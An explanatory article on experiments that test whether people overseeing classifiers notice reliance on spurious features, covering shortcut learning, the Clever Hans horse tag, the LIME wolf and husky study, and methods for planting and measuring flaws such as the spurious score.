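# Do people notice when a model relies on irrelevant features? Tests of human oversight with deliberately flawed classifiers

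## Irrelevant features and the reason for building a flawed model on purpose

In tests of human oversight with deliberately flawed classifiers, researchers train a model to depend on something irrelevant, show the model to people, and record whether they notice. The method is part of explainable AI, the field that develops ways to show what a model's output depends on. An early example, from 2016, used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and researchers were still running such tests in 2026. The tests bear on whether the person in charge of an AI system can tell when it is right for a bad reason.

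### How a classifier picks up the wrong feature

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. It learns its rule from examples that developers have marked with the correct category, called the label. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs mostly match the labels. A feature is any property of the input that the rule can use, such as the outline of an animal, the colour of the ground under it, or text in the corner of the photograph.

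A classifier can learn to use any feature that separates the categories in its training examples. If nearly all the cows in a collection stand on grass, a rule that detects grass does almost as well as one that detects cows. Grass is then a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but has "no meaningful connection" to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use that phrase in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* and add that it takes expertise in the subject to decide whether a feature is spurious. Their example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a hand. The tag has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but if it appears on the X-rays of one age group, a model that estimates age can use it. Other writers call the same thing a shortcut, a confounder or a Clever Hans effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility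 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities behind these terms mostly cite their own members.

In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the researchers removed the link between shape and position. At least three features could be used to classify the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures indicates that shape is the intended one, although people take that for granted.

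The rule a network learns depends partly on which rule is simplest to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small case. The true label is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on, so neither input predicts the label alone. The data also contain a spurious feature with a much simpler, straight-line relation to the label. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the spurious feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. When the spurious correlation is as strong as possible, the network always ends up relying on the spurious feature.

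Newer and larger models still rely on irrelevant features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 publicly available models that link images with text, and finds that the size and curation of the training data are the more reliable predictors of robustness to spurious features.

### Why test accuracy misses it

Developers normally split their collection of examples at random, train a classifier on one part, and report its held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on the rest. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a spurious feature, because the feature coincides with the correct answer in both parts of a random split.

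In a hypothetical collection of photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. Model A classifies the animals using only the ground, while Model B uses their shape and misclassifies 5% of them, whatever they stand on. The developers hold out photographs of 100 cows and 100 camels from the collection for testing. Later they gather another 200 photographs elsewhere, where only 55% of the cows stand on grass and 55% of the camels stand on sand.

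| Test photographs | Ground fits the animal | Model A (ground) correct | Model B (shape) correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 held out from the same collection | 190 | 190 (95%) | 190 (95%) |
| 200 from elsewhere | 110 | 110 (55%) | 190 (95%) |

If a model uses only the spurious feature, its accuracy equals the share of test examples in which that feature agrees with the label. Model A's 95% accuracy therefore measures how often the feature and the label agree in the collection.

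The held-out photographs contain a clue only because ten of them show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Model A gets all ten wrong, and Model B gets nine or ten right. But someone has to sort the photographs by ground to notice this, and nobody will do that unless they already suspect that the ground matters. Ten photographs are also very few. Delzer and Bender ran into both difficulties when they compared several methods for correcting flawed models. Sorting examples by hand is often infeasible, and exceptions are so scarce that choosing between models on held-out data is unreliable.

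### A horse, a horse classifier and a hip-fracture model

The nickname "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that performed in Germany in the early 1900s and seemed to read, count and do sums, tapping out its answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described his tests of the horse in *Clever Hans*. When the horse was shown a numeral that nobody present could see, it tapped the right number 8% of the time, against 98% when the questioner knew the answer. With large blinders on, it was right in 6% of the trials in which it could not see the questioner and in 89% of those in which it could. The horse was watching for a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it as the taps reached the correct number.

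Pfungst then confirmed this by controlling the cue himself. He asked the horse to add 3 and 4, kept still until it had tapped 14 times, and got 14 as the answer. He also noted that onlookers who did not know which movement to look for never saw it, however closely they watched him.

A century later, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described a similar case in a machine. The researchers examined a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. Its training pictures came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. When the researchers cut the tag out of one of these pictures, the classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted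 the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The model's scores did not reveal that it relied on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a neural network that relied on the horse and rider, using average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without one. The tag-reading model scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%, although the network was far ahead across all twenty categories, 72.12% to 59.99%. The tag was in the test pictures as well as the training pictures, and it went unnoticed for almost a decade.

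The better model also relied on an irrelevant feature. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software added at the borders to make each picture square. The researchers missed this when they looked through heat maps (displays of which parts of a picture counted most) for all twenty categories. They found it only when they ran a program that grouped the heat maps by similarity.

The second case is medical and less clear-cut. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network on hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. It reached an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen fracture above a randomly chosen non-fracture, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same X-rays were also enough to identify the scanner model, with an AUC of 1.00, and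 fractures were more common on some scanners than on others.

To find out what the model's AUC of 0.78 depended on, the researchers rebuilt the test set so that the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures. Matching age and sex gave an AUC of 0.76. Matching all recorded patient traits, including body mass index, pain and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67. When they also matched hospital variables such as scanner, department and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, no better than chance. The 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues reports that accuracy fell from 76% to 56% on test sets in which half the cases were fractures. Another group's hip-fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 under the same check, although fewer variables were available for matching.

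Later papers, including one by Adebayo and colleagues, cite this as a model that relied on scanner type. The experiment supports a slightly broader claim, because the researchers balanced scanner type together with about a dozen other variables and did not isolate it. Some of those variables, such as old age and a recent fall, are relevant to hip fractures, though the make of the scanner is not. Telling the relevant variables from the irrelevant ones requires the expertise mentioned in the definition.

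### What an overseer sees and has to decide

An overseer must judge whether a model, or one of its outputs, can be relied on. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, which a hospital is about to deploy. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images. She has to notice the tag, realise that the output depends on it, and hold back a model whose accuracy looks fine. Some laws now require this general kind of oversight.

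Other overseers judge single outputs. A radiologist who receives a fracture score combines it with what she knows about the patient, and if the score already reflects the patient's age or the urgency of the order, she counts the same evidence twice. When Badgeley and colleagues simulated this, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a single model given both. The loss is small, but it means that a feature that is harmless when a model works alone can reduce accuracy when the model advises a person.

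Accuracy will not help the overseer, so she needs another way to examine the model. In this field, an explanation is any display meant to show what a model's output depends on, and the tests use four main kinds.

A heat map, also called feature attribution, marks the parts of an input that weighed most in the output. In the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, every pixel *p* of an image *x* receives a relevance score *R*ₚ, and the scores add up to the model's output *f*(*x*):

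$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

Other methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. For Model A, a good heat map of a cow in a meadow would highlight the meadow. The viewer still has to work out which feature of the highlighted region matters, whether its colour, its texture or the hooves standing in it.

Concept-based explanations are closer to a verbal description. In one common version, an analyst names a property, such as stripes, supplies example images of it, and measures how strongly the model's output responds to it. This method can only test properties that someone has thought of. Another version shows viewers a set of images that activate the model in a similar way and lets them name the shared property.

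A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that shows what would alter the output. The change is usually as small as the method can make it. If Model A's answer flips from "cow" to "camel" when the grass turns to sand and the animal stays the same, comparing the two pictures shows that the model relies on the background.

The last kind ranks the training examples by their influence on the model's output for a given input. The overseer sees the photographs that most influenced the model to classify this animal as a cow, and has to spot what they have in common. If they all show cows on lawns, this could reveal that the model relies on the grass, but she may notice only the cows.

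### Why researchers plant the flaw themselves

Published discoveries such as the horse tag make explanations look useful for oversight. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with other studies, in which practitioners struggled to find spurious features with similar tools. Selection may explain part of the discrepancy, because people write up their discoveries but leave no record of the times they looked at a heat map, saw nothing odd and approved a bad model.

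Watching people oversee ordinary models would not show whether they notice reliance on irrelevant features, because there is no independent record of what those models rely on. If the engineer approves the knee model, nobody can tell whether she was right without first establishing what it relies on, which is what she was trying to find out. If she rejects it because a heat map is bright in one corner, she may have caught a flaw or misread noise.

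Researchers plant a flaw in a model so that they can tell whether people judge it correctly. They choose a spurious feature, such as a tag, and paste it onto the training images of one category only. They train the flawed model on these images and check that adding the tag to a new image changes its answer. For comparison, they prepare a sound model for the same task and check that it doesn't rely on the tag. Then they show participants the models' outputs, usually with explanations, and ask for a judgement. The correct response is to reject only the flawed model, so the researchers can mark every answer.

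The test includes a sound model because a participant who distrusts every model will reject all the flawed ones too. The hit rate is the share of flawed models that overseers reject, and it means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound models they reject. A model counts as sound here if it doesn't rely on the irrelevant feature being tested, even if it relies on others. The network that ignored the copyright tag would therefore have counted as sound in a test about tags, although it relied on padding.

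Planting the flaw also lets the researchers control what participants know about it. They can tell some participants which spurious feature might be present and leave others, the blinded participants, uninformed like the knee engineer. This would be hard to do with a flaw that is already well known.

However, a planted flaw has to be one that somebody could think of, and it is often easy to see. The hip-fracture model had no visible tag, and whatever it drew on was spread over scanners, departments and patients. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a method for finding unanticipated associations in models that link images and text, still counts features that are invisible or previously unknown as a challenge for every existing approach to detection. Catching a planted tag therefore doesn't show that overseers would catch a less visible feature. If they miss a tag that is in plain view and highlighted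 by an explanation, there is little reason to expect them to notice that a model relies on which scanner took the image.

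## The wolf and husky test of 2016

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier deliberately built to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. 27 graduate students were asked whether they trusted it, first after seeing only its outputs and again after seeing explanations of those outputs. After the explanations, fewer students trusted the classifier, and roughly twice as many named snow as a feature it might be using. Later tests keep most of this design.

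### How LIME explains an output

The explanations came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The name is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that the program never looks inside the classifier. It only sends inputs and reads the answers, so it works with any classifier. For a photograph, it produces a kind of heat map in four steps:

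1. It divides the photograph into patches, each an area of similar colour. A typical photograph yields about a hundred.
2. It makes many altered copies of the photograph. In each copy it hides a random selection of the patches under a plain colour such as grey.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the category in question, here "wolf".
4. It fits a linear model to the results. This model has one number for each patch, the coefficient, and predicts the classifier's output by adding a constant to the coefficients of the visible patches. Copies that are closer to the original photograph count for more in the fit.

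The viewer then sees the patches with the highest coefficients. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the software's usual settings: 1,000 copies, a coin flip for each patch in each copy, and five patches shown to the viewer.

A linear model is easy to read but far too simple to describe a neural network in general. LIME fits a linear model to match the classifier only near one photograph, much as a straight line can follow a short stretch of a curve. Its explanations are therefore "local" (the "L" in LIME), and the explanation of one output may not hold for the next.

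Ribeiro and colleagues write the method as a minimisation:

$$\min_{g\in G}\;\bigl[\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the photograph, *f* the classifier, and *g* a candidate from the family *G* of linear models. The explanation is the candidate with the lowest total. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates the classifier on the altered copies:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

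Each *z* is an altered copy, and *z′* is the list of ones and zeros that records which of its patches are visible. The weight π*ₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*,*z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast. The second term, Ω, keeps the explanation short enough for a person to take in. It is zero if *g* uses at most *K* patches and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum under this limit is impractical, so LIME picks *K* patches with the lasso, a regression method that drops weak predictors, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

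### An example with three patches

Suppose a photograph of a husky has only three patches: the snow, the husky and a pale sky. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.90. With three patches there are only eight possible copies, so random selection is unnecessary and the whole calculation fits in a table. Under the software's default formula, a copy with a share *t* of its patches hidden has a closeness weight of exp(−8(1−√(1−*t*))²).

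| Snow | Husky | Sky | Probability of "wolf" | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | visible | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| visible | visible | hidden | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| visible | hidden | visible | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| hidden | visible | visible | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| visible | hidden | hidden | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| hidden | visible | hidden | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| hidden | hidden | visible | 0.10 | 0.24 |
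| hidden | hidden | hidden | 0.10 | 0.00 |

If all eight copies counted equally, each coefficient would be the average output with the patch visible minus the average with it hidden. This agrees with a formula Garreau and Mardaoui derive for equal weights.

- Snow: (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.70)/4 − (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70
- Husky: (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 − (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.45 − 0.45 = 0
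- Sky: (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 − (0.70 + 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10

With the closeness weights, the coefficients become about 0.75 for the snow, 0.00 for the husky and 0.15 for the sky. The sky's coefficient rises because the sky matters only when the snow is visible, and the snow is visible in most of the copies that resemble the original. With *K* = 1, LIME would display only the snow, so a viewer would see that the classifier called this animal a wolf without using the animal itself.

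The colour that covers the hidden patches can affect the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe covering them with grey, but the software's default is the average colour of the patch itself. With that default, an evenly white patch of snow would stay white when "hidden", and the classifier's output would hardly change. Garreau and Mardaoui note more generally that an important patch can get a coefficient near zero if its replacement looks like the original.

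For a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) reconstructed the test on a small scale, training a new wolf and husky classifier on ten photographs of each animal without access to the original images or settings. LIME highlighted snow for a wolf in snow and for a husky in snow, but nothing for a husky without snow. LIME had made copies of that last picture with patches covered in grey, which never added white, so the classifier labelled every copy a husky and every coefficient was zero. The highlighted patches also changed with the random seed, the number of copies and the covering colour, although the reliance on snow remained recognisable.

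Using patches also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the label.

### The classifier and the ten photographs

Ribeiro and colleagues picked 20 training photographs by hand, so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They extracted features from the photographs using an early layer of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained on other images. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, on those features. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose. They do not report how many of the 60 predictions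 fitted this pattern.

Some retellings present the classifier's flaw as an accident. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay about a similar tale in which a network learns to recognize the weather instead of tanks, quotes a 2017 article that describes the wolf classifier as a network that "learned incorrectly". Ribeiro and colleagues state that they trained it badly on purpose, to see whether people would detect the problem. Their experiment is therefore evidence about people and doesn't measure how often classifiers develop such flaws by accident.

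Each participant first saw the classifier's predictions, without explanations, for a balanced set of ten wolf and husky images. Eight predictions were correct. The classifier mistook a wolf with no snow behind it for a husky, and a husky in snow for a wolf.

These two mistakes are strong clues, because the rule "snow means wolf" fits all ten outputs, while "the classifier recognises the animals" fits only eight. An attentive participant could work out the flaw from the photographs alone. Overseers usually have less evidence. In the hypothetical collection of cows and camels, where 5% of the animals stand on the unusual ground, ten randomly chosen photographs would include no exceptions about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

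Ribeiro and colleagues chose 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations. The participants were asked whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They then saw the same ten photographs again with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the written answers to decide who had identified the snow.

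### Results

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the flawed model | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

In the terms used for later tests, the hit rate rose from 17 of 27 (63%) to 24 of 27 (89%). Ribeiro and colleagues say the participants were also much more certain about the snow the second time, but give no figures for this.

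The table's two rows show how many people trusted the model and how many named the snow. Before the explanations, 17 people distrusted the model but only 12 named the snow, so at least five rejected the model without naming its flaw. They may have objected to two errors in ten predictions, or thought ten examples too few to justify trust. Ribeiro and colleagues give the second reason for the low initial trust. After the explanations, three people trusted the model and only two failed to name the snow, so at least one person named the snow and still trusted the model.

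An overseer should ideally reject the flawed model and know why. Before seeing the explanations, at most 12 of the 27 people did both, since only 12 named the snow. Afterwards at least 22 did, since only three trusted the model and only two did not name the snow.

### How much of the change could be chance

Ribeiro and colleagues report no significance test. The usual test for comparing two percentages would treat the answers as coming from 54 different people, but the same 27 people answered twice. McNemar's test suits such paired answers because it uses only the answers of people who changed their minds. If the explanations made no difference and people changed their minds at random, a change in either direction would be equally likely.

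Let *b* be the number of people who changed in the more common direction and *c* the number who changed in the other. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven among *b* + *c* coin flips:

$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The published table gives only totals. The number of people who trusted the model fell from ten to three, so *b* − *c* = 7. The fall could range from seven people stopping and nobody starting to ten stopping and three starting. Mentions of snow rose by 13, and at most two people can have dropped it, since only two failed to name it at the end. The paper's code repository, *lime experiments*, has instructions for experiments with simulated users but no participants' answers that would show how many people changed in each direction, so the best anyone can do is calculate every possible case.

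| Answer | Changed in the main direction | Changed in the other direction | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7 | 0 | 2 × 1/128 = 0.016 |
| Trust | 8 | 1 | 2 × 10/512 = 0.039 |
| Trust | 9 | 2 | 2 × 67/2,048 = 0.065 |
| Trust | 10 | 3 | 2 × 378/8,192 = 0.092 |
| Snow | 13 | 0 | 2 × 1/8,192 = 0.0002 |
| Snow | 14 | 1 | 2 × 16/32,768 = 0.0010 |
| Snow | 15 | 2 | 2 × 154/131,072 = 0.0023 |

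The result for snow holds however the answers pair up, with a p-value always below 0.003. The p-value for trust could be above or below the conventional threshold of 0.05, depending on unpublished numbers. The first two rows are probably closest to the truth, because few people would start to trust a classifier after learning that it relies on snow. This is a guess, and the published table would have needed two more numbers to settle the question.

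The exact test is also rather strict. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p variant, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. In the 9,595 scenarios they examined, its false positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5%. For trust, it gives p-values from 0.008 to 0.057, so one of the four cases is still above the 0.05 threshold.

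The combined measure, rejecting the model and naming the snow, gives slightly stronger evidence than trust alone. In the least favourable case that fits the totals, 15 people started to meet both criteria and five stopped, and the exact p-value is 2 × 21,700/1,048,576 = 0.041. The measure's disadvantage is that nobody specified it before the results were known.

### What may have changed the answers

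A low p-value makes chance an unlikely cause of the change, but it does not show that the explanations caused it. The participants also saw the photographs a second time and answered the same question again. Being asked again can suggest that the first answer missed something. To separate these influences, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the ten photographs twice without explanations. If five more people in that group had named the snow the second time, the explanations would account for about eight of the 13 additional mentions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) used a later version of the task, with comparison groups that saw either no explanation or an uninformative one.

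Even so, a second look is unlikely to account for the whole rise. Nearly everyone who had missed the snow named it after seeing an explanation that highlighted it. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to learn whether explanations can lead to insights about a classifier, and they acknowledged that their sample was small. The snow result is good evidence that explanations can do this, because the participants understood from the display what the classifier was using.

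The fall in trust is harder to interpret, partly because of its p-value and partly because nobody judged a sound model. The test therefore could not measure how often people would wrongly distrust one. An explanation made of ragged patches might lower trust in any classifier, even one that relies on the animals. The participants were also inclined to distrust from the start, since 17 of the 27 rejected the classifier before they saw any explanation.

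In a larger experiment in the same paper, people did compare a worse classifier with a better one, but those classifiers sorted newsgroup texts about religion.

The classifier's reliance on snow was also an easy flaw to find. Snow covers a large part of the photograph, is easy to name, lies in patches that LIME can mark, and is obviously not part of a wolf. All 27 participants judged the same flawed classifier, so more participants would have made the percentages more precise without showing whether the result holds for another flaw.

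Finally, although nobody told the participants about the snow, their courses had taught them that classifiers can rely on irrelevant features like this, and the third question asked directly how the algorithm told the animals apart. Twelve of them noticed the snow without help. The engineer with the knee model may have similar training, but nobody asks her that question. A hospital manager without that training could see the same highlighted snow and think it a sensible clue, since wolves do live in snowy places.

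## Building a flawed classifier and proving that it uses the irrelevant feature

To run a test like the one with wolves and huskies, researchers need a classifier that relies on an irrelevant feature, and evidence that it does. Ribeiro and colleagues described how their classifier behaved but gave no count. Later researchers have planted flaws in several other ways and measured the reliance. This measurement matters because a classifier may not use a feature even when its training data make that feature useful.

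### Ways to plant a flaw

Selecting the training examples, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, keeps every picture genuine, so participants see nothing that looks edited. But the collection must contain enough examples of the unwanted combination, and the selected examples may have other things in common. For example, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes selected recordings of applause with and without laughter in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (2026). Of the 30 clips without laughter that they examined, 21 had labels for crowd sounds and 15 for music.

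Adding a mark to pictures of one class gives researchers more control, because they can compare two versions of a picture that differ only in the mark. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a sheep and cow classifier trained on sheep pictures with a patch pasted on. It then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. The mark should not cover the features that distinguish the classes, because that would change the task. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) kept its coloured squares clear of those features, placing them in a fixed corner for foxes and cats and in random places for birds. A square looks more out of place in a photograph of a bird than a hospital tag does on an X-ray.

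Swapping backgrounds produces a flaw much like reliance on grass or snow, but researchers need an outline of every animal to cut it out. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, object that the pasted pictures look artificial and make participants suspect the background. They instead generated synthetic pictures of abstract animals, so that they could tie colour or shape to the label separately. Because nobody has prior beliefs about such animals, participants are easier to compare, but the task is less like judging an X-ray.

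Researchers can also write the decision rule by hand, as in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), where a model predicts that Black male candidates will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 image models by joining two detectors, one for an object such as a bird and one for a condition such as a beach. A bird on a beach gets the full score, and a bird anywhere else gets a reduced one. This model is certain to rely on the beach, provided that the beach detector works. A drawback is that some heat maps are made by tracing an output back through a single trained network, whereas these models combine two detectors.

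Finally, researchers can simulate a model's outputs instead of building a model. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, invented both the answers and the explanations of an AI that solved mazes. This lets researchers control exactly what participants see. However, the result applies to the invented explanations, and a real explanation method may produce much less clear ones.

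For most image tests, adding a mark to one class is the best starting point because it allows the most direct proof that the classifier relies on the irrelevant feature. Using selected examples is more realistic but makes reliance harder to prove, as in the audio study.

### A classifier may not learn the planted flaw

Bolaños and colleagues paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they trained one classifier on clips in which the companion sound always accompanied the target, and another on clips without the companion. Both classifiers were trained on the same clips for the other four categories. They then tested both classifiers on target clips with and without the companion. If a classifier relies on laughter to detect applause, it should do worse on applause clips without laughter.

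Each score in the table averages the share of target clips that the classifier recognised and the share of other clips that it correctly rejected. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the difference in score between the two kinds of test clip for the classifier trained without the companion.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion: tested with it | Trained with companion: tested without it | Difference | Difference for the other classifier |
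|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.075 | −0.098 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | −0.006 | −0.035 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 0.083 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.130 | 0.006 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.268 | 0.000 |

Four classifiers did significantly worse without the companion sound. The dog classifier did not (p = 0.433), although every dog clip in its training data contained a clock. If researchers had used it in an oversight test, they would have marked participants wrong for approving it, even though there was no sign that it relied on the clock.

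The dog test could have missed a weak reliance on clocks, because there were only about 50 test clips per category and each dog score has a margin of error of 0.066. The bird result is also less clear than its p-value suggests. Bird clips with wind were easier even for the classifier trained without wind, by 0.083, so nearly half of the 0.176 may come from the recordings themselves. This can happen because the clips with and without wind are different recordings. Researchers who use a pasted mark can avoid this problem by testing the same picture with and without it.

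### Contamination and the spurious score

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues planted flaws by adding a feature to every training image of one category, the target class. They call this step contamination. In a set of 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, divided into five age groups, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto every image from the pre-puberty group. They also tried a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as the added feature, and used X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They trained five models of each kind from different random starting points, because training runs on the same data can turn out differently.

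To measure reliance, they define a spurious score. They start with images that lack the feature and set aside those that the model already assigns to the target class. They add the feature to the rest, and the score is the share that moves to the target class:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\bigl(f(x^{+})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the category the model assigns to image *x*, *x*⁺ is the same image with the feature added, and *j* is the target class. Adebayo and colleagues count a model as flawed if its score is above 0.85 for one of the planted features, and as sound if its score is below 0.1 for every planted feature and every class. The hand X-rays have three features and five classes, so a sound model must score below 0.1 on all 15 combinations.

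Suppose that researchers test two models on 200 hand X-rays without tags.

| | Model trained with tags | Model trained without tags |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays without a tag | 200 | 200 |
| Already assigned to pre-puberty | 40 | 38 |
| Remaining X-rays | 160 | 162 |
| Move to pre-puberty when the tag is added | 144 | 8 |
| Spurious score | 144/160 = 0.90 | 8/162 = 0.05 |

The model trained with tags counts as flawed. The second model passes for this feature and class but must pass on 14 more scores to count as sound. If the researchers had kept the X-rays already assigned to pre-puberty, the second model would have scored (38 + 8)/200 = 0.23 and failed, only because some of the children really were that age.

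The thresholds are conventions, and a model that scores 0.5 is neither flawed nor sound by this standard. Researchers can discard it or use it in a separate test of partial reliance. A score of 144 out of 160 images has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.84 to 0.94, so the true score could be just under the threshold. A few hundred more images would settle whether it is.

A high score may also mean that any edit to the picture disturbs the model. Sixt and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they changed one attribute of their synthetic animals at a time. Changing the block shape, which they had tied to the label, altered 3.9% of the model's answers, but changing the background colour, which they had not tied to the label, still altered 2.6%. The only clear difference was that changing the shape pushed the output in a consistent direction, while changing the colour did not. A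 simple precaution is to paste a neutral mark of the same size in the same place and compute the score again. If the neutral mark changes the output on nearly as many images as the tag does, the model isn't responding to the tag itself.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, includes a check that uses real, unedited texts. It takes texts that contain a cue but whose label contradicts it, and measures how often the model still predicts the label associated with the cue. It then compares this with how often the model predicts that label for texts without the cue. The check needs counterexamples, and a fully contaminated training set has none because every tagged X-ray in it belongs to the pre-puberty group.

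### Testing the feature alone

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. To check whether it relied on the backgrounds, they tested it on pictures of empty sky and empty forest. It gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time, the same as its accuracy with the animals in place.

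This proves that the background is enough for the model to reach its answer, but not that the model ignores the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone. An image of a bird in front of a bamboo forest would show whether the animal or the background determines the model's answer when they conflict. The spurious score creates such a conflict, because the tag indicates one age group and the bones another.

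Zhou and colleagues propose a way to force a model to rely on an irrelevant feature. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then add a mark to the picture according to the new label. A model that ignores the mark has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.5 the original picture gives no information about the new label, so a model that scores 95% on a reasonably large test set must be using the mark. Of the 100 models they trained this way on pairs of similar bird species, 70 scored above 95%.

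Label flipping makes half the labels false, which is a disadvantage in a test with human participants. A participant who can tell the birds apart will see that the model is wrong about half the time and reject it without finding the mark. Label flipping therefore suits tasks in which participants cannot easily judge the answers.

### Choices that make the flaw easier or harder to find

A tag sits in one place and is easy to name, while a blurred background is spread over the picture and easy to overlook. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps for the flawed hand models with an ideal map that marked only the planted feature, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The four heat-map methods they tried scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. Zhou and colleagues varied visibility more finely by keeping a watermark in the same region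 and changing its font size from 7 to 15 pixels.

An overseer who finds one flaw in a model may stop looking for a second. Li and colleagues tested an automated agent on ten models with two planted conditions each. The agent found both conditions in 80% of cases when a model needed both for its full score, but in only 20% when either was enough. Each percentage is based on five models, and the agent is a program, though a person could easily stop early for the same reason. Anyone who plants two flaws should decide in advance whether participants have to name both.

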